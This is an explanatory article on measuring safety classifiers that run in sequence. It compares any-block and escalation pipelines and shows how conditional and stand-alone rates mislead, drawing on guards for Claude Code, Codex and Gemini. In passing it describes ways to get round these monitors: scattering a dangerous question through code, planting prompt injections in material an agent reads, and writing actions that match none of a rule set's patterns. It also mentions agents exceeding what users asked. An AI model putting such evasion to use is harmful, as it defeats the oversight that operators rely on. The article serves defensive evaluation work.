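# Comparing safety classifiers that run in sequence: the rates of each stage and the rates of the whole system

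## How safety classifiers are chained and which rates can be reported

A safety classifier is an automated check that sorts an AI system's inputs or outputs into those to allow and those to block. It is usually a much smaller program than the model it guards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a typical case. Small AI systems check whether users are asking the company's Claude Fable 5 model for restricted biology work, and whether the model's answers are harmful. When one of them flags something, the service blocks it by handing the request to a less capable model. Other services block by returning an error message, or by not letting a software agent run a command it has proposed.

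Many classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, or misses (harmful content that the classifier doesn't flag), but increases false positives (benign content that it flags).

Companies often run several of these checks in a row, and the most obvious reason is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. The cheaper alternative they studied at Google DeepMind is a probe, a very small model that takes as input the numbers the guarded model already computes internally, so it adds almost no computation. Classifiers that reason through a written policy are slow as well as expensive. OpenAI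 uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own reasoning classifier assesses, according to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

Chaining classifiers can save a lot of compute, though not all of the reported savings come from the chaining. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a light classifier passed only about 10% of traffic on to a heavier one. The compute used for checking fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with an earlier single classifier. A newer version of the heavy classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.8 for the split into two stages.

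The other reason is that there is more than one thing to inspect. For agents (AI systems that act through software tools), Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four checkpoints: the user's input, the call that the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content that the tool returns, and the final output. Material that looks harmless at one checkpoint may look harmful at another. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that scatters the pieces of a dangerous question through a body of computer code and tells the model to put them together. The pieces can pass a check on the input and often become detectable only after the model has begun to answer.

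A stage in such a sequence can be a classifier, a fixed rule, a human reviewer, or the guarded model's own trained tendency to refuse. In the coding agent Claude Code, permission rules act first and a two-stage classifier reviews what remains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that this arrangement is the default for new sessions on most subscription plans.

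### Any-block and escalation

There are two basic ways to connect the stages. They differ in which cases the later stage receives and in what happens when the earlier stage flags a case.

In an **any-block pipeline**, either stage can block, and the later stage receives only what the earlier one let through. A concert venue works this way when staff check tickets at the gate and then search the bags of people whose tickets were valid. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the same design in a commercial AI service. Classifiers first examine the user's prompt, and the request fails with an error if the prompt falls in a filtered category at a filtered severity level. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and classifiers examine that too. If the answer is filtered, the service withholds it, or cuts it off partway if it was already appearing on the user's screen.

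In an **escalation pipeline**, the later stage receives only what the earlier one flagged, and it makes the final decision. In breast cancer screening, for example, only patients with a suspicious mammogram are sent for a biopsy, and the biopsy determines the diagnosis. A flag from the first stage only sends the input on for further checking, so Cunningham and colleagues could set their light first classifier to flag far more traffic than they would want to refuse.

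The arrangement also determines which mistakes a later stage can correct. In an any-block pipeline, the second stage may catch harm that the first missed, but it cannot unblock a harmless request that the first blocked. In an escalation pipeline, the second stage can clear the first stage's false alarms, but it never sees harm that the first stage let through. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured how much harm is lost this way in web traffic screening, where a fast model sees every request and passes the suspicious ones to a slower examiner. They trained a detector without examples of path traversal, a family of attacks that use a request to reach files that should be off limits, and allowed the detector to escalate at most 5% of benign traffic. Over ten training runs, it escalated between 50% and 81% of the path traversal attacks, so even a perfect examiner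 would have missed the rest.

A variant of escalation passes on only the cases about which the first stage is uncertain. A shop assistant selling alcohol does this: the grey-haired customer gets the bottle, the obvious child does not, and only someone of doubtful age has to show an identity card, which then decides. Kramár and colleagues write the rule with two thresholds. Let *s* be the probe's score, and let τ₁ be lower than τ₂:

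- if *s* ≤ τ₁, allow the request;
- if *s* ≥ τ₂, block it;
- if *s* lies between the two, ask the language model and follow its verdict.

Combining the probe with a language model gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, with the language model handling about 8% of prompts, although the error bars were wide. Unlike in plain escalation, the first stage here can block a case by itself. How many cases it sends on depends on how far apart its two thresholds are. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) sets them at an equal distance, or margin, on either side of a central threshold. In its example, the central threshold is 0.15, so a margin of 0.05 sends on scores from 0.10 to 0.20, and a margin of 0.15 sends on scores from 0 to 0.30. The wider margin takes more computation but misses fewer harmful cases.

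Real systems mix these designs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a monitor that works as an escalation pipeline. In the monitor, a fast classifier determines whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" then decides whether the response is risky enough to block. Since either the model or the monitor can stop an answer, the two together form an any-block pipeline with an escalation pipeline inside it. The fast classifier detects topic, not harm, so it can correctly flag a student's homework question on viruses that the safety reasoner then correctly lets through.

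### Rates that compare decisions with the truth

Four common rates can be calculated only if someone knows which cases were actually harmful. Each is a fraction, and most problems with these rates come from the denominator.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | benign cases blocked | all benign cases |
| Recall | harmful cases blocked | all harmful cases |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | harmful cases let through | all harmful cases |
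| Precision | harmful cases blocked | all blocked cases |

Recall and miss rate share a denominator and add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. For a stage that refers cases to a later stage, the rates count cases flagged instead of cases blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the same denominators for its false positive and false negative rates.

An outside test of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first three rates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguarded model on one set of requests it should refuse and another it should answer. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the first set and allowed 95.3% of the second. So its recall was 82.9%, its miss rate 17.1% and its false positive rate 4.7%.

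Precision can't be calculated from those figures alone, because it also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 requests arrive and half are harmful, a system with the same recall and false positive rate blocks 4,145 harmful requests and 235 benign ones, for a precision of about 95%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, the same system blocks about 83 of those and about 465 of the 9,900 benign requests, and precision drops to 15%.

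Recall also depends on which cases the testers count as harmful. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex on synthetic prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that the agent reads. The reviewer denied 99.3% of the cases in three categories of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to outside parties. When the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure was 90.2%. The researchers say that most of the extra misses were too mild to deserve a denial. That may well be right, but the same reviewer's recall still differs by nine points depending only on which cases are in the denominator.

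When cases are unlabelled, an operator can still report a block rate (or flag rate), the share of all cases that a stage or system blocks or flags. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on live traffic. This is not strictly a false positive rate, because some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful. But when harmful traffic is very rare, the share of benign traffic flagged cannot be much higher than the overall flag rate.

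### Conditional, stand-alone and end-to-end rates

All of these rates come in three versions once a system has more than one stage. A small invented example makes them easy to tell apart. Classifiers A and B both judge the same 1,000 requests, each without regard to the other's verdict:

| | B blocks | B allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A blocks** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **A allows** | 100 | 600 | 700 |
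| **Total** | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The **stand-alone rate** is the rate a stage would have if it judged every case, so its denominator is all the cases that enter the system. When each stage judges all 1,000 cases, A blocks 300 and B blocks 250, so their stand-alone block rates are 30% and 25%.

The **conditional rate** is a stage's rate among the cases that reached it. The first classifier's conditional rate equals its stand-alone rate because every case reaches it. For the second classifier, the denominator depends on the arrangement. When A runs first, an any-block pipeline sends B the 700 requests that A allowed, while an escalation pipeline sends B the 300 that A flagged.

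A pipeline's **end-to-end rate** is the rate of a final outcome among all cases that entered it. An any-block pipeline stops every request that at least one classifier would block, or 400 of the 1,000 (150 + 150 + 100). An escalation pipeline stops only the 150 that both would block.

| Block rate | Denominator | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A, stand-alone | all requests | 300/1,000 | 30% |
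| B, stand-alone | all requests | 250/1,000 | 25% |
| B, conditional, any-block | requests A allowed | 100/700 | 14.3% |
| B, conditional, escalation | requests A flagged | 150/300 | 50% |
| Any-block pipeline, end-to-end | all requests | 400/1,000 | 40% |
| Escalation pipeline, end-to-end | all requests | 150/1,000 | 15% |

B's verdict on each request is the same in every row. The table of counts would not be enough to work out the results of the variant that passes on only uncertain cases, because those results depend on A's scores and the table includes only A's yes-or-no verdicts.

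When the cases have true labels, the rates in the previous table have the same three versions, with one more restriction on the denominator. For example, B's conditional recall is the share of harmful requests reaching B that it catches, while the pipeline's end-to-end recall is the share of all harmful requests that the pipeline ultimately blocks.

Publications report different versions of these rates, sometimes within a single document. Cunningham and colleagues set the second classifier of their first two-stage system to a stand-alone rate of 0.1%, meaning that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when used on its own. For their final system, they report an end-to-end rate of 0.05% from a shadow run, in which the system records its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. The drop from 0.1% to 0.05% can't be attributed to the first stage,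 because the two figures come from different systems and different traffic.

Codex is a clearer example because Trębacz and colleagues give the counts. The agent normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files and run local commands without asking permission. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to cross its boundary. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. Its conditional approval rate is therefore 713 of 720, or about 99.0% (the published rate, from a sample of real traffic, is 99.1%), while the end-to-end approval rate is 9,993 of 10,000, or 99.93%. The difference is easier to see in the denial rates, which are just under 1% of the actions that reached the reviewer and 0.07% of all actions. An end-to-end rate must also specify which outcome it counts. After four of the seven denials,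 the agent found a safer way to continue, so only 3 actions in 10,000 ended with the agent halting and asking the user a question.

These counts are not enough to calculate the reviewer's stand-alone rate. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer does not run on routine actions that the sandbox already allows, so the snapshot does not show how many of the other 9,280 actions the reviewer would have denied.

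## Why a later classifier can look stricter or more lenient than it is

In the invented example of 1,000 requests, classifier B is slightly more lenient than classifier A, with a stand-alone block rate of 25% against 30%. But B's conditional block rate is 14% in the any-block pipeline and 50% in the escalation pipeline. An engineer who reads only the escalation pipeline's logs will see that A flags 30% of the requests it receives and B blocks 50% of those it receives, and may well conclude, wrongly, that B is the stricter classifier.

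The difference comes entirely from which requests B receives.

Suppose an operator takes a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same verdict on the same request, and puts an exact copy behind it. In an any-block pipeline, the copy receives only requests that the original allowed. It allows them too, so its conditional block rate is 0%. In an escalation pipeline, the copy receives only requests that the original flagged, and it blocks 100% of them. The copy looks lenient in the first pipeline and strict in the second, even though it is the same classifier. In both pipelines, the system blocks exactly the requests that the original would block by itself.

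Real classifiers that use language models only come close to this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a language model grading answers sometimes changed its verdict on an identical prompt, even with its randomness setting at zero. A copy of such a model would block slightly more than 0% in the any-block pipeline and slightly less than 100% in the escalation pipeline.

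### How the two conditional rates relate to the stand-alone rate

The law of total probability says that the rate in a whole group is the average of the rates in its parts, weighted by the size of each part. Here the parts are the requests that A flags and the requests that A allows. Reading the vertical bar as "given that":

P(B blocks) = P(B blocks | A flags) × P(A flags) + P(B blocks | A allows) × P(A allows)

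With the numbers from the example, this is 50% × 30% + 14.3% × 70%, which is 15% + 10%, or 25%.

B's stand-alone rate is an average of its two conditional rates, so it lies between them. If B's rate on the requests that A flags makes it look stricter than it is, its rate on the requests that A passes must make it look more lenient than it is. The two conditional rates are equal only when A's verdict carries no information about B's. In the example, B would then block 75 of the 300 requests that A flags, or 25%, but it actually blocks 150 of them.

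B can also block a smaller share of what A flagged than of what A allowed. If A and B detected different kinds of harm and both flagged only 30 of the same requests, B would block 10% of what A flagged (30 of 300) and 31% of what A allowed (220 of 700).

Most pairs of safety classifiers agree more often than they would by chance, both because they are built to detect harm and because they often miss the same harmful requests. These two reasons have different consequences for how to interpret a published rate.

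### The share of harmful requests and their difficulty

The same law applies to the requests that reach B, this time with harmful and benign requests as the parts:

B's conditional block rate = *h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

Here *h* is the share of harmful requests among those that reach B, *r* is B's recall on those harmful requests, and *f* is its false positive rate on the benign ones. An earlier stage can change any of the three.

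To isolate the effect of *h*, suppose B catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of benign ones, whether or not A flagged them. Of 10,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful. A flags 800 of these and 900 of the 9,000 benign requests.

| Requests that B receives | Harmful | Benign | B blocks | Block rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,350 | 13.5% |
| Requests A allowed | 200 | 8,100 | 585 | 7.0% |
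| Requests A flagged | 800 | 900 | 765 | 45.0% |

B's block rate is more than six times as high on requests that A flagged as on requests that A passed, even though B's recall and false positive rate are the same in both groups. An operator with true labels can remove this part of the problem by reporting the two rates separately, since recall counts only harmful requests and the false positive rate only harmless ones.

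Difficulty still affects a classifier's measured recall when the requests are labelled. In a set of 1,000 harmful requests, 800 might be easy to recognise because they ask for something dangerous in plain words, and 200 might be hard because the user has disguised them. If a guard (a classifier that protects a model) catches 95% of the easy requests and 40% of the hard ones, it catches 760 + 80 = 840 in total, so its stand-alone recall is 84%.

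Now the operator puts a simple filter in front that blocks every easy request and none of the hard ones. The guard receives the remaining 200 requests and catches 80 of them, so its recall drops to 40%. All 1,000 requests are harmful, so a change in the share of harmful requests can't explain the drop. The whole system now catches 880 of the 1,000, more than the guard caught alone. If the filter instead escalated the easy requests to the guard and let the hard ones through, the guard's recall would be 95%.

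Even among requests that are all harmful, two classifiers tend to be right or wrong on the same ones. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes its effect on medical tests, where recall is called sensitivity. When two tests have positive dependence, the second test's sensitivity is higher among people who tested positive on the first and lower among people who tested negative. Negative dependence has the opposite effect.

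Measurements on real classifiers show that the size of the effect can vary. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on the same 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose. One check used 174 rules to search the text of each action for suspicious patterns. The others were language models acting as judges, including one from Anthropic's Opus series and one from its smaller Haiku series. Because every check judged every action, we can calculate the Opus judge's recall when it runs after either the rules or the Haiku judge. These figures count a referral to a human as a catch.

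| Harmful actions that the Opus judge receives | Number | Caught | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All harmful actions | 560 | 501 | 89% |
| Those the rules missed | 75 | 68 | 91% |
| Those the Haiku judge missed | 59 | 30 | 51% |

The rules and the Haiku judge have similar recall on their own, at 87% and 89%. Putting the rules first barely changes the Opus judge's recall, but putting the Haiku judge first nearly halves it. So an earlier stage's recall doesn't predict how much it will change the recall of the next stage. That change depends on whether the two stages miss the same cases.

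A case that is hard for one classifier can be easy for another. In one of Yang's three collections of test cases, which covers areas such as cloud administration and databases, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions because their patterns weren't written for that kind of work. Each of the four language-model judges caught at least 43 of those 46. However, the Opus judge misclassified many of the same actions as the Haiku judge.

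It is less clear why the judges share so many misses. Some actions may be hard for any language model to assess, or the judges may share a specific weakness. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the shared misses beyond those expected by chance, depending on how one measures difficulty and on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch. That range is too wide to settle the matter. In an experiment with seven safeguards around open-weight chat models, Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that difficulty explains much of the tendency of different safeguards to fail together.

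In Yang's test, no attacker adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the 174 patterns could write harmful actions that match none of them. The judge would then receive different actions from the 75 above, and the 91% figure might not hold for them.

Benign requests also differ in difficulty. The ones that an earlier stage flags are those that look harmful, so a later stage usually has a higher false positive rate on them than on ordinary traffic. In Claude Code, both stages of the classifier use the same model and the same prompt, except for a final instruction that tells the fast first stage to lean towards blocking and the second stage to reason carefully. Anthropic reports that the first stage flags 8.5% of benign actions and that the two stages together block 0.4%. Out of 10,000 benign actions, 850 reach the second stage and it blocks 40 of them, a conditional false positive rate of about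 4.7%. This would look poor next to another classifier's stand-alone rate of 1%, but the second stage's rate is measured only on actions that the first stage flagged.

The guarded model can similarly affect the error rate of a filter that checks its answers. Palo Alto Networks compared guardrail products and found that output filters generally had low false positive rates, which it attributed largely to the models. A well-trained model refuses harmful requests and rarely writes anything objectionable in reply to a benign one, so the filter has little to flag by mistake. The same filter might have a noticeably higher false positive rate behind a less careful model. A model's refusal rate likewise depends on the guard in front of it. In one test from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a guard blocked 28 of 100 prompts and the model refused 34 of the other 72, or 47%. That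 figure may differ from the share of all 100 prompts that the model would refuse without the guard.

### The same effect in medicine and computer vision

Medical researchers have known about the role of difficulty for decades and call it spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein and illustrates it with a hypothetical pregnancy test. The test would look better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or very unlikely to be, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

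A doctor who decides which patients to test acts as an earlier stage. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, model a cheap tuberculosis test that responds only to fairly large amounts of bacteria. They estimate that it would detect 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people who reported a cough at screening, and 68% among people who sought care for their symptoms. People with more bacteria tend to have worse symptoms, so selecting people by symptoms also selects for cases the test can detect.

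Engineers in computer vision have built the effect into how they train their systems. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, describe a face detector that runs 38 classifiers in sequence, a design that Kramár and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own. The detector divides a photograph into many small windows, and each classifier either rejects a window or passes it on as a possible face, as in an escalation pipeline. A very simple first classifier can keep every face in a test set while discarding 60% of the windows that contain no face.

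Viola and Jones train each later classifier on the windows that got past all the earlier ones, so its non-face examples are the earlier classifiers' mistakes, such as shadows that resemble eyes and a nose. They note that these examples are harder than typical ones, and that at the same detection rate, later classifiers have higher false positive rates. These higher rates don't mean that the later classifiers are worse, because the system sends them only the windows that its simpler classifiers did not reject.

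### Comparing two guards behind different filters

These effects can reverse a comparison between two products. Suppose guard X catches 95% of easy harmful requests and 40% of hard ones, as before, and guard Y catches 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. X is better at both. But X runs behind a strict filter that removes all 800 easy requests, while Y runs behind a loose filter that removes only 200 of them.

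| | Guard X | Guard Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy requests received | 0 | 600 |
| Hard requests received | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful requests caught | 80 | 540 |
| Conditional recall | 40% | 67.5% |
| Stand-alone recall | 84% | 70% |

If both operators publish the recall they observe in their own systems, Y appears to be far ahead, but switching the guards reverses the result. Behind the loose filter, X catches 650 of 800 requests, or 81%. Behind the strict filter, Y catches 60 of 200, or 30%. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn against the same kind of comparison in medicine, for instance between a new test evaluated on hospital patients and a national screening programme.

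Testing both guards behind the same filter makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to that filter. Suppose a third guard, Z, catches 70% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. Its stand-alone recall is 68%, the lowest of the three, but behind the strict filter it catches 60% of what it receives, while X catches 40% and Y 30%. A company that already has the strict filter and wants to catch as much harm as possible should choose Z. The conditional rate is the useful one for that company, provided it was measured behind the company's own filter.

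Alotaibi and Ahmed add that an estimate made with safeguards in one order does not carry over to the same safeguards in another order. This is partly because some safeguards change prompts as well as filter them. They may add text to a prompt or alter some of its characters, so a later classifier judges a different text from the one the user sent.

### What the Codex approval rates can be compared with

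In the April 2026 snapshot of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, selection also makes the automated reviewer's approval rate differ from the whole system's. The sandbox acts as the earlier stage, and 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. It approved about 99% of those 720, while 99.93% of all 10,000 went ahead.

The 99% figure could be compared with the figure for another reviewer that judged the same 720 requests, such as a person or a later version of the software. According to Anthropic, OpenAI had released a new version by August 2026. The 99% figure can't be compared with the figure for a reviewer behind a different sandbox because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, the ratios depend on how the user has configured the sandbox.

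Suppose an administrator adds rules that allow 360 of the 713 approved actions without review. The reviewer now receives only the remaining 360 requests and denies the same 7 as before. Its approval rate falls from 99.0% to 98.1% and its denial rate doubles, so it looks stricter, but the same actions go ahead. Such rules are common. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

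The 99.93% figure measures how often the agent's actions go ahead under the whole arrangement, and it can reasonably be compared with the figure for a different sandbox or reviewer on the same work. It is a poor measure of how lenient the reviewer is, because 9,280 of the 9,993 actions that went ahead never reached the reviewer. Even if the reviewer denied all 720 requests, the end-to-end approval rate would be 92.8%.

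Neither figure shows how much harm the reviewer catches. The team measured the 99% approval rate on requests that users had approved, so the remaining 1% is closer to a false positive rate than to a measure of how well the reviewer detects harm. The team measured recall on separate sets of synthetic cases. In one set, the agent goes beyond what the user asked for, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of those cases.

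Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic, and the Codex reviewer approves 99% of the requests it sees. This doesn't show that the users are stricter, because the requests come from different products with different rules about what needs approval. The 97% rate also doesn't show how well users catch dangerous commands, because most everyday prompts are probably harmless. To compare people with its own classifier, Anthropic tested both on the same cases. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%.

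Claude Code's classifier blocks 0.4% of benign actions and the Codex reviewer denies 1% of requests, but these rates don't show which is stricter, because the two check different kinds of actions. In Claude Code, fixed rules allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, and the classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In Codex, many shell commands run inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer receives requests to go beyond the sandbox, which according to OpenAI include blocked network connections and edits outside the permitted folders. Claude Code's classifier therefore probably receives more routine commands, and would block a smaller share of what it receives even if it were as strict as the Codex reviewer.

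The denominators may also differ in whether they include calls that fixed rules allow automatically. Anthropic describes its sample as 10,000 real tool calls by employees but doesn't say whether it excludes those calls. If they are included, the 0.4% is more comparable to the 0.07% of all actions that Codex denied than to the 1%.

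## Predicting the whole system from its stages

An engineer planning a pipeline often has the published recall and false positive rate of each of two classifiers and wants to predict the rates of the combined system. Simple formulas give these rates, but they require the later classifier's conditional rates, and publications usually report the stand-alone rates.

For example, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the filter from the previous section flags the 800 easy ones. The guard catches 95% of those and 40% of the 200 hard ones, or 84% of all 1,000.

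In an escalation pipeline, the system blocks a harmful request only if the filter flags it and the guard then blocks it. The filter flags 800 and the guard blocks 95% of those, so the system blocks 760. In general, for a first stage A and a second stage B:

Escalation recall = A's recall × B's recall on the harmful cases that A flags

In an any-block pipeline, the system blocks everything the filter catches, plus whatever the guard catches among the rest. That is 800 plus 40% of 200, or 880:

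Any-block recall = A's recall + A's miss rate × B's recall on the harmful cases that A misses

Both formulas also work for false positives, with benign cases in place of harmful ones. A longer chain repeats the same step, using each stage's rate on the cases that reach it. Ten escalation stages that each keep 99% of the harmful cases they receive together keep about 90%.

It is tempting to put the guard's stand-alone recall of 84% into both formulas, since that is the figure its developer would publish. The results are wrong in opposite directions:

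| | With the conditional rate | With the stand-alone rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escalation recall | 80% × 95% = 76% | 80% × 84% = 67.2% |
| Any-block recall | 80% + 20% × 40% = 88% | 80% + 20% × 84% = 96.8% |

The error in the any-block row is large when expressed as misses, though it may look modest in the table. The stand-alone rate predicts that 32 harmful requests in 1,000 will get through, but 120 do.

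Yang's counts from the previous section show that the shortcut of multiplying miss rates can be nearly right or badly wrong. For the Opus judge and the rules, it predicts that about 8 of the 560 harmful actions would get past both, and 7 did. For the Opus and Haiku judges, it predicts about 6, but 29 got past both.

### Conditional dependence as a covariance

In the table above, the stand-alone rate is off by 8.8 percentage points in both rows. The errors are equal because both come from the overlap between what the filter flags and what the guard catches.

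Let *a* and *b* be the stand-alone recalls of A and B. If the two classifiers flagged harmful cases independently of each other, they would both flag a share *a* × *b* of them. The conditional covariance, *c*, is the difference between the real share and that product:

*c* = P(both flag | harmful) − *a* × *b*

The filter and the guard both flag 760 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so *c* is 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.84, or 0.088. The recall of either pipeline follows directly:

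- Escalation recall = *ab* + *c*
- Any-block recall = *a* + *b* − *ab* − *c*

Multiplying stand-alone rates is therefore exact when *c* is zero. When *c* is positive, it underestimates the recall of an escalation pipeline and overestimates that of an any-block pipeline.

Benign cases have a separate covariance, and its effects on the two pipelines are reversed. If two classifiers tend to raise false alarms on the same benign requests, an escalation pipeline will have more false positives than multiplication predicts, and an any-block pipeline will have fewer. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern for pairs of medical tests. An any-block pipeline therefore works best with classifiers that miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms on the same benign ones, while an escalation pipeline works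 best with classifiers that catch the same harmful requests but raise false alarms on different benign ones.

It is hard to judge whether a covariance of 0.088 is large or small, because the possible range depends on the two recalls. Dividing the covariance by √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)) gives a correlation, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two verdicts always match. The filter and guard have a correlation of 0.60.

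### What the stand-alone rates can establish

Even without any data on the overlap, the stand-alone rates limit how large or small it can be. The filter flags 800 harmful requests and the guard catches 840. They can't both flag more than 800. Together they make 1,640 flags on only 1,000 requests, so at least 640 requests must get two. As a formula, the share that both flag lies between these bounds:

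- lower bound: *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative
- upper bound: the smaller of *a* and *b*

The escalation pipeline's recall equals this share, so it is between 64% and 80%. The any-block pipeline's recall is *a* + *b* minus this share, so it is between 84% and 100%. An engineer who knows only the two stand-alone recalls can't narrow either range without an assumption.

For false positives, the bounds can be very wide relative to the prediction. Pokharel and colleagues modelled a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 followed by a laboratory PCR test, with sensitivities of 70% and 90% and false positive rates of 3% and 2%. They assumed independence in their main results. If a diagnosis requires both tests to be positive, the predicted sensitivity is 63%, which is close to the bounds of 60% and 70%. The predicted false positive rate is 3% × 2%, or 0.06%, which is 48 people out of 80,000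 without the infection. But the upper bound is 2%, or 1,600 people, which would occur if everyone with a false positive PCR result also had a false positive antigen result.

If two safety classifiers each block 1% of benign requests on their own, an escalation pipeline that combines them might block one benign request in 10,000 or one in 100, and their stand-alone rates aren't enough to determine which.

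Reversing the order of the stages changes their conditional rates but not the final result, as long as each stage gives the same verdict in either position. The order can also considerably change how often each stage has to run. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, a population of 100,000 with 20% infected needs 16,400 PCR tests if the antigen test comes first, while everyone needs one if the PCR test comes first.

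### A repeated test for bowel cancer

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the problem using a test for traces of blood in stool. They used records of 1,309 adults with symptoms whose family doctors had sent samples to an Oxford hospital laboratory. Each patient took the test twice, and 10 had colorectal cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive both times | 8 | 63 |
| Positive only the first time | 1 | 66 |
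| Positive only the second time | 0 | 48 |
| Negative both times | 1 | 1,122 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1,299** |

The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers. Suppose doctors count a patient as positive if either test is positive, as in an any-block pipeline. If the two tests missed cancers independently, the repeat would find 90% of those the first test missed, and the combined sensitivity would be 90% + 10% × 90%, or 99%. In the data, the repeat missed the same cancer as the first test, so the combined sensitivity was still 90%.

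That comparison depends on a single patient. Fanshawe and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98% for the observed sensitivity. Even if the true sensitivity were 99%, about 10% of groups of ten cancer patients would include at least one miss.

The 1,299 patients without cancer are much stronger evidence. If the two tests were independent, about 245 of them would have had at least one positive result, and 177 did. A small part of that gap is due to the second test being positive slightly less often than the first, but most of it is due to people who tested positive twice. Given each test's positive rate in the data, we would expect 11 such people if the tests were independent, and there were 63. A clinic that required two positive results before referring a patient would therefore have almost six times as many false alarms as multiplying the two tests' positive rates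 predicts.

When data on the overlap are missing, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend calculating the result for several plausible levels of dependence. For the repeated test, assumed correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give combined sensitivities of 96.8%, 94.5% and 92.2%. The corresponding false positive rates are 16.6%, 14.4% and 12.2%, compared with 18.9% under independence and 13.6% in the data. A developer who has the published recall of each of two classifiers but no joint test could report a range of results calculated the same way.

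### Why classifiers from one model family tend to err together

Two classifiers built on related language models can come close to being the same test run twice. They were probably trained on much of the same text, so they may share gaps in knowledge. They also usually process the same words, so harmful content disguised well enough to get past one has a good chance of getting past the other.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, calculate how much shared errors could reduce the benefit of a second stage in a system that checks whether attacks on an AI model succeeded. In their example, 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A crude scorer flags 45 of those and 285 of the failed attacks, so its precision is only 14%. A judge then reviews the 330 flagged cases. If its errors are independent of the scorer's, it keeps about 38 of the successes and 29 of the failures, which raises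 precision to 57%. The improvement shrinks as the judge repeats more of the scorer's mistakes, and if it repeats them all, precision stays at 14%. These figures come from assumed error rates, not from measurements of real judges.

Two uses of the same model can differ enough to be worth combining, though how much they differ has to be tested. Claude Code's two stages share a model and nearly the whole prompt, yet the second, which reasons before it answers, clears most of the first stage's false alarms. Noumi and colleagues conclude that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay, which is too strong as a general rule.

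Having the stages examine different evidence may reduce shared errors more reliably. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which uses the guarded model's internal activity, with two classifiers that read the text of the conversation. On attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with those of the better text classifier than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with that text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. All three were built from Anthropic's own models and trained on the same kind of data, so classifiers from one developer can still differ in useful ways. The correlations are between rankings of scores, so they don't give the covariance of yes-or-no verdicts that the formulas need.

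Claude Code uses two checks against prompt injection. One scans the material that the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, for hostile instructions. The other is a classifier that reviews the agent's actions without seeing that material or the agent's own explanations. An attacker therefore can't use the material to persuade the classifier directly, but can still steer the agent towards an action that looks harmless. Anthropic expects getting past both checks to be much harder than getting past either one, but has not published a joint detection rate.

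### Claude Code's two stages

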